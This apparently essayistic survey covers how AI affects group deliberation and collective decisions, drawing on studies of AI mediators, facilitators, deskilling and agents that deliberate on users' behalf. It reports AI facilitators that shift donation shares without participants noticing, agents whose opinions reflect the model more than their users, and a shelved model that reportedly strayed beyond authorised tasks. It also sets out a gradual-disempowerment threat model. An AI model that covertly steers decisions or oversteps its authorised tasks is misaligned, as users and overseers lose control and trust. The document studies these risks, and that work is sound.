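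Two competitors gave up the chance to publish or exploit a famous result and jointly warned the public. This looks like joint restraint for a good reason, though both companies also depend on the internet they were protecting and would have faced ruinous blame for a leak. Their restraint also has limits. According to Digg's summary, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Their joint statement announced new safeguards and restricted access but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that slowing the research would be a mistake because others will make the same discoveries.

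The world can respond quickly in this case mainly because a replacement already exists. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, and both companies will now switch to them in the first half of 2027. The US standards agency asked cryptographers in 2016 for designs that could resist future quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024, before anyone knew of these weaknesses.

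They were preparing for a different threat, and their work also protects against this one partly by luck. But they started early on a problem that might have been decades away, which is patience in Sandberg's sense. The remaining lag depends on how long banks, hospitals and governments take to replace their old software, and many have barely begun.

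## Whether AI makes groups wiser or weaker

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in the internet's cryptography while testing new AI models, but people still have to agree on the repairs and pay for them. Such work makes up much of the response lag. In the early 2000s, Americans began to object to the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and campaigners took 20 years to work out a fairer formula, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). If AI could shorten such discussions without making them worse, people could deal with new dangers much faster. But people who leave their discussions to AI may lose the ability to hold them, and with it the ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

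### How the Habermas Machine finds agreement

Google DeepMind researchers named their AI mediator the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

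Five people, who never talk to one another, each spend five minutes writing a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements for the group. Another predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the machine runs a simulated election with these predictions as the votes. The people then rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the people rank those too. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

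In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for success. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a fairly narrow margin over amateurs who had no chance to revise their work. Revising the machine's statements in response to criticism made more difference. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time, and in a separate test they ranked drafts that used their criticisms above new drafts that ignored them.

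Opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everybody took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent, while groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not converge. The AI may not have caused this, however, because opinions converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won. Private consultation with any competent mediator may be enough to bring opinions closer.

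The machine's statements also reflected dissenting views. Dissenters made up 29 per cent of members on average and had 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements. Their weight rose to 36 per cent after they criticised those statements.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. It is unclear whether this made the assembly wiser, because its members heard no expert witnesses and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group share a mistake, the machine will repeat it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection from the critic Volpe that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. A mediator trained to maximise approval might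 smooth over a disagreement that the group needed to have.

### Better answers and unnoticed steering

A task with a known right answer avoids part of this difficulty. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew four facts about each candidate, and each member also knew two that the others did not. The private facts pointed each member towards a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups usually do this badly, because people prefer to discuss what everyone already knows.

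In two thirds of the groups, an AI followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against a hasty agreement, but it did not know the right answer. With the AI, 57 per cent of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 33 per cent without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. But Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a last dissenter agreeing with the other two members.

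AI did less for groups that had to settle a question of values. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, although the transcripts show that people took part just as unequally with one as without. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI influenced the result.

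Parisi and colleagues found the steering in an exploratory analysis, so other researchers should try to reproduce it. If the steering is real, it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the public will notice when an AI mediator favors one side. An AI that helps a committee find out what its members know could be very useful in deciding whether a new system is dangerous. Letting the same AI help decide how much danger is acceptable is a worse idea, at least if nobody compares the results with a different model's.

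AI could save time mainly through scale. Writing a statement in seconds instead of minutes would hardly have shortened the kidney dispute, but an AI can take in a thousand opinions, which no human mediator can do. Tessler and colleagues admit in their later paper that it is already hard to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions includes some that the AI made up. They suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

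This makes errors easier to find, but it can also distort the result. If every stage adopted the majority view, a proposal could win with 216 supporters out of a thousand, because it would need only six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than majority rule does, but someone would still have to check that a small, well-placed group could not win this way.

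### A measured will of humanity

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want to apply such methods to everybody alive. They think the most powerful AI systems and institutions should pursue what humanity wants for the future, and that software can measure this. Konya works for Remesh, which makes such software.

They define a person's will as her considered preferences among all possible futures, so far as these determine what she voluntarily does. The will of humanity is then the set of everyone's individual wills. They picture it as a very large table, with a row for each person and a column for each item that might describe a future, such as a limit on global temperature. The entry *w*ᵢⱼ records how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. If *m*ⱼₖ is the degree to which a possible future *k* includes item *j*, that future's score for person *i*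 is

*s*ᵢₖ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*m*ⱼₖ

This gives billions of scores for every future, but a government or an AI system can do only one thing at a time. It therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's scores into one choice. Suppose humanity were three people, who scored a new AI system as follows.

| | Release now | Release in a year | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
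| Person 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Given the same scores, a rule that maximises the total would release the system now, pairwise majority voting would release it in a year, and a rule that protects whoever is worst off would never release it. Adding up scores also rewards exaggeration. If Person 3 claimed scores of 0, 0 and 10, the total for never releasing the system would rise to 17, the highest of the three. List and Pettit showed that some rules, such as majority voting on each question separately, can make a group contradict itself.

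Konya and colleagues accept that their proposal requires an aggregation rule, but they do not say which one is right. This leaves out the most political part of the problem, because whoever chose the rule would have more influence over the future than anyone in the table.

They also acknowledge how little anyone could measure. Suppose each person on earth added one item to the table and then judged other people's items, one every ten seconds, without sleeping, for a year. Together they would fill in about 0.04 per cent of the table. Someone would have to decide which questions to ask, and a program would have to guess the remaining answers. The table also has no rows for people not yet born. In Hauser's experiments, each group of players could empty the pool at the expense of later groups. Following even a perfect measurement of what living people want could likewise use up what later generations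 need.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that there is a definite collective will to measure, because what people want depends partly on how they are asked and changes as they hear from one another. They would therefore use AI summaries to guide public debate, but never to make binding decisions. They recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews a single "voter of the year" and then works out who should govern the country. Even if its answer were accurate, the other citizens would not have had to think about the question.

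Summaries that only inform a group are much less useful, however, when the group has to act. The voting groups in Hauser's experiment preserved their pools because the vote bound everyone. A legislature that receives only summaries still has to decide, and it may be as slow as before.

### What would make a machine wise

Perhaps AI could supply good judgment as well as faster discussion. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi, the wisdom researcher Igor Grossmann and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as the ability to deal successfully with intractable problems. Calculation cannot settle these problems, for example because nobody can list the possible outcomes or because the values at stake have no common measure. Deciding how long to hold back a dangerous AI system is intractable in both ways.

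On their account, a wise person has a stock of simple strategies and knows when to use them. They imagine a leading heart specialist who consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. "Trust your judgment" and "trust people who know more" are both good rules for a doctor, but here they conflict. The specialist needs what psychologists call metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct her own thinking. She uses it to recognize what information she lacks, to choose the rule that fits the case, and to stop herself when a rule that usually works is about to produce something absurd.

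Johnson and colleagues think AI research has concentrated on the strategies and neglected metacognition. The models they discuss were overconfident and sometimes said they could do things they couldn't. Those models are now old, but the problem persists in more capable ones. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, reportedly had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A model that could identify the limits of its knowledge and its assigned job would be both wiser and safer.

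They see this as an alternative to giving AI a particular set of values, since people disagree about which values to choose. But Aristotle would probably call what they define cleverness rather than wisdom, because a machine could handle uncertainty very well while pursuing a bad goal. The psychological theories they review mostly avoid this problem by requiring a wise person to care about the common good, which brings back the disagreement about values.

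A wise machine would not automatically make its users wise. A committee that always took its advice would be like Aristotle's man who speaks correctly only because somebody prompted him. That dependence might not matter if the committee only wanted to survive, but it would matter as soon as the committee had to choose between two machines that disagreed, or judge whether the one it relied on had changed.

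### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Deger Turan (who also worked on the will-of-humanity proposal) and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it treats them badly enough, they can strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out its orders.

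AI could gradually remove the reasons a government has to serve its people. One company replaces some of its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors have to follow. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from the owners of AI and less from workers, so it has more reason to please the owners. It can run its offices and police with AI systems, which don't go on strike. The owners can spend their money on lobbying and on AI-made media that influence what voters want. Each step makes the next one easier, and nobody has to intend the outcome. People might still have the vote, but a government could ignore the result with few consequences.

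This forecast describes a process that nobody has yet seen in full. The nearest comparison is with governments funded by oil, many of which tax their citizens lightly and largely ignore them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Governments also spend a great deal on pensioners, whose work they do not need, though pensioners vote in large numbers and have working relatives. So the process is not inevitable, and Norway's example suggests that political rights are safer if people establish them before the government can do without their work.

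Something similar could happen inside the AI companies quite soon. Employees there have influence because the companies need them, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 when they helped get Altman back by threatening to leave. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. As AI also takes over more of the research, a threat to resign, which is one of the few checks on these companies that works within days, will carry less weight.

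The loss would also make institutions learn more slowly. A company often discovers its mistakes because workers complain or quit. If it no longer employs them, it needs another way to find out. Without one, it would be like Wiener's patient with ataxia, who could move his legs but walked unsteadily because he could not feel where they were.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

Ess (2025), a retired professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, thinks the damage starts within individuals. Much like Vallor, he believes people gain judgment, patience and empathy only by exercising them. If AI systems take over decisions from judges and civil servants, he argues, those people will slowly lose their practical judgment, which he calls "deskilling". Worse, beginners will have no cases to practise on and will never acquire it, which he calls "no-skilling". He compares students who let a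 chatbot write their essays to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copied the answers from the back of the book and thought they were cheating the teacher.

Ess offers an argument rather than data. His essay appeared in *Being Human in 2035*, a collection of nearly 200 responses published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, which canvassed experts again in 2026. Neither canvass used a random sample, so even if most contributors shared his pessimism, most experts might not. The essays are a useful source of hypotheses, and researchers have begun to test Ess's.

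The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Students who used an ordinary chatbot while practising mathematics solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one. When they took an exam without the chatbot, they scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had never had it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers solved even more of the practice problems, and did no worse on the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot.

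Adults may have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in 2026 that programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about it, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. The study had only 52 participants. Among those who used the AI, the ones who asked it for explanations tended to do better than the ones who asked it for code.

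Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. It is still the most worrying of these results, because the doctors already had the skill they may have lost.

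None of these studies measured patience or practical wisdom, and missing a growth is a different kind of error from misjudging whom to trust. But they suggest that the effect depends on who does the thinking. The students who got hints still had to solve the problems themselves. The Habermas Machine resembles the hints version, because its users have to write their own opinions and criticise the drafts. A group that used it regularly might even become better at arguing, but it would get no practice from a system that wrote its members' opinions for them.

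### Joining the group or replacing it

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people who are not there. An agent interviews its user once and keeps notes. It then joins new debates on its own initiative, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements other agents propose. The user can inspect and correct everything the agent does, and receives a weekly email reminder to do so.

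Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. There is reason to doubt that the rest were satisfied with what their agents wrote. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic did, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Low and colleagues think the agents may be expressing what the underlying model tends to write rather than what their users believe.

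AI agents also agree too readily when they stand in for people. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person's initial answer to an AI agent. In the fairest comparisons, the groups of agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. The agents' agreement did not indicate whether they were right.

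Sandberg suggests that AI systems could become part of the collective agent. This is plausible on Pettit's account of group agency. Most groups already use rules and procedures to construct their voice, and an AI that drafts statements for members to amend could be another such procedure. But if the members stop amending the drafts, the AI may have replaced them as the source of the group's decisions, even though the group keeps its name and everyone goes along with what it does.

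Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured something close to this difference. They formed groups of 24 with varying proportions of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, they paired members at random, and each member described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions became, and whether people moved towards the agents' original wording or the agents moved towards the people's.

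| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

With a few agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did alone, and it settled on the kind of description people used, such as a sitting rabbit. With many agents it agreed almost as well, but it settled on the agents' kind of description, which listed triangles and squares. Being outnumbered does not fully explain why people shifted. When a third of the group were agents, a person met an agent in about 35 per cent of rounds and an agent met a person in about 70 per cent, yet people still changed their descriptions more than the agents, whose descriptions were similar from the start.

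The groups were small, with three agents in one and six people in another, and describing a shape matters much less than deciding when to release an AI system. But it is disturbing that where there were the most agents, people adopted the shared description while liking it less. An outsider who saw only the strong agreement could easily mistake it for a decision people had made together.

People move towards a good teacher's views, so moving towards an AI's is not always a bad sign. A better test is to change one side at a time. The group's decision should change if only the people change their minds, and should mostly stay the same if only the AI model is changed. An AI that meets both conditions has joined the group, but one whose model determines the decision whatever the people think has replaced them. When Chen and colleagues substituted a weaker model in the group that was one third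 agents, the similarity of the final descriptions rose from 0.53 to 0.73, so that outcome depended a good deal on the model.

The operators of websites like Habermolt could run such a test now. After the agents vote on a question, the operators could interview a random sample of users about it, let those users rank the statements themselves, and recount the vote with the users' rankings in place of their agents'. If the winning statement often changed, the agents would not be representing their users. The interviews would take some of the time the website is meant to save, but a few hundred users would probably be enough.
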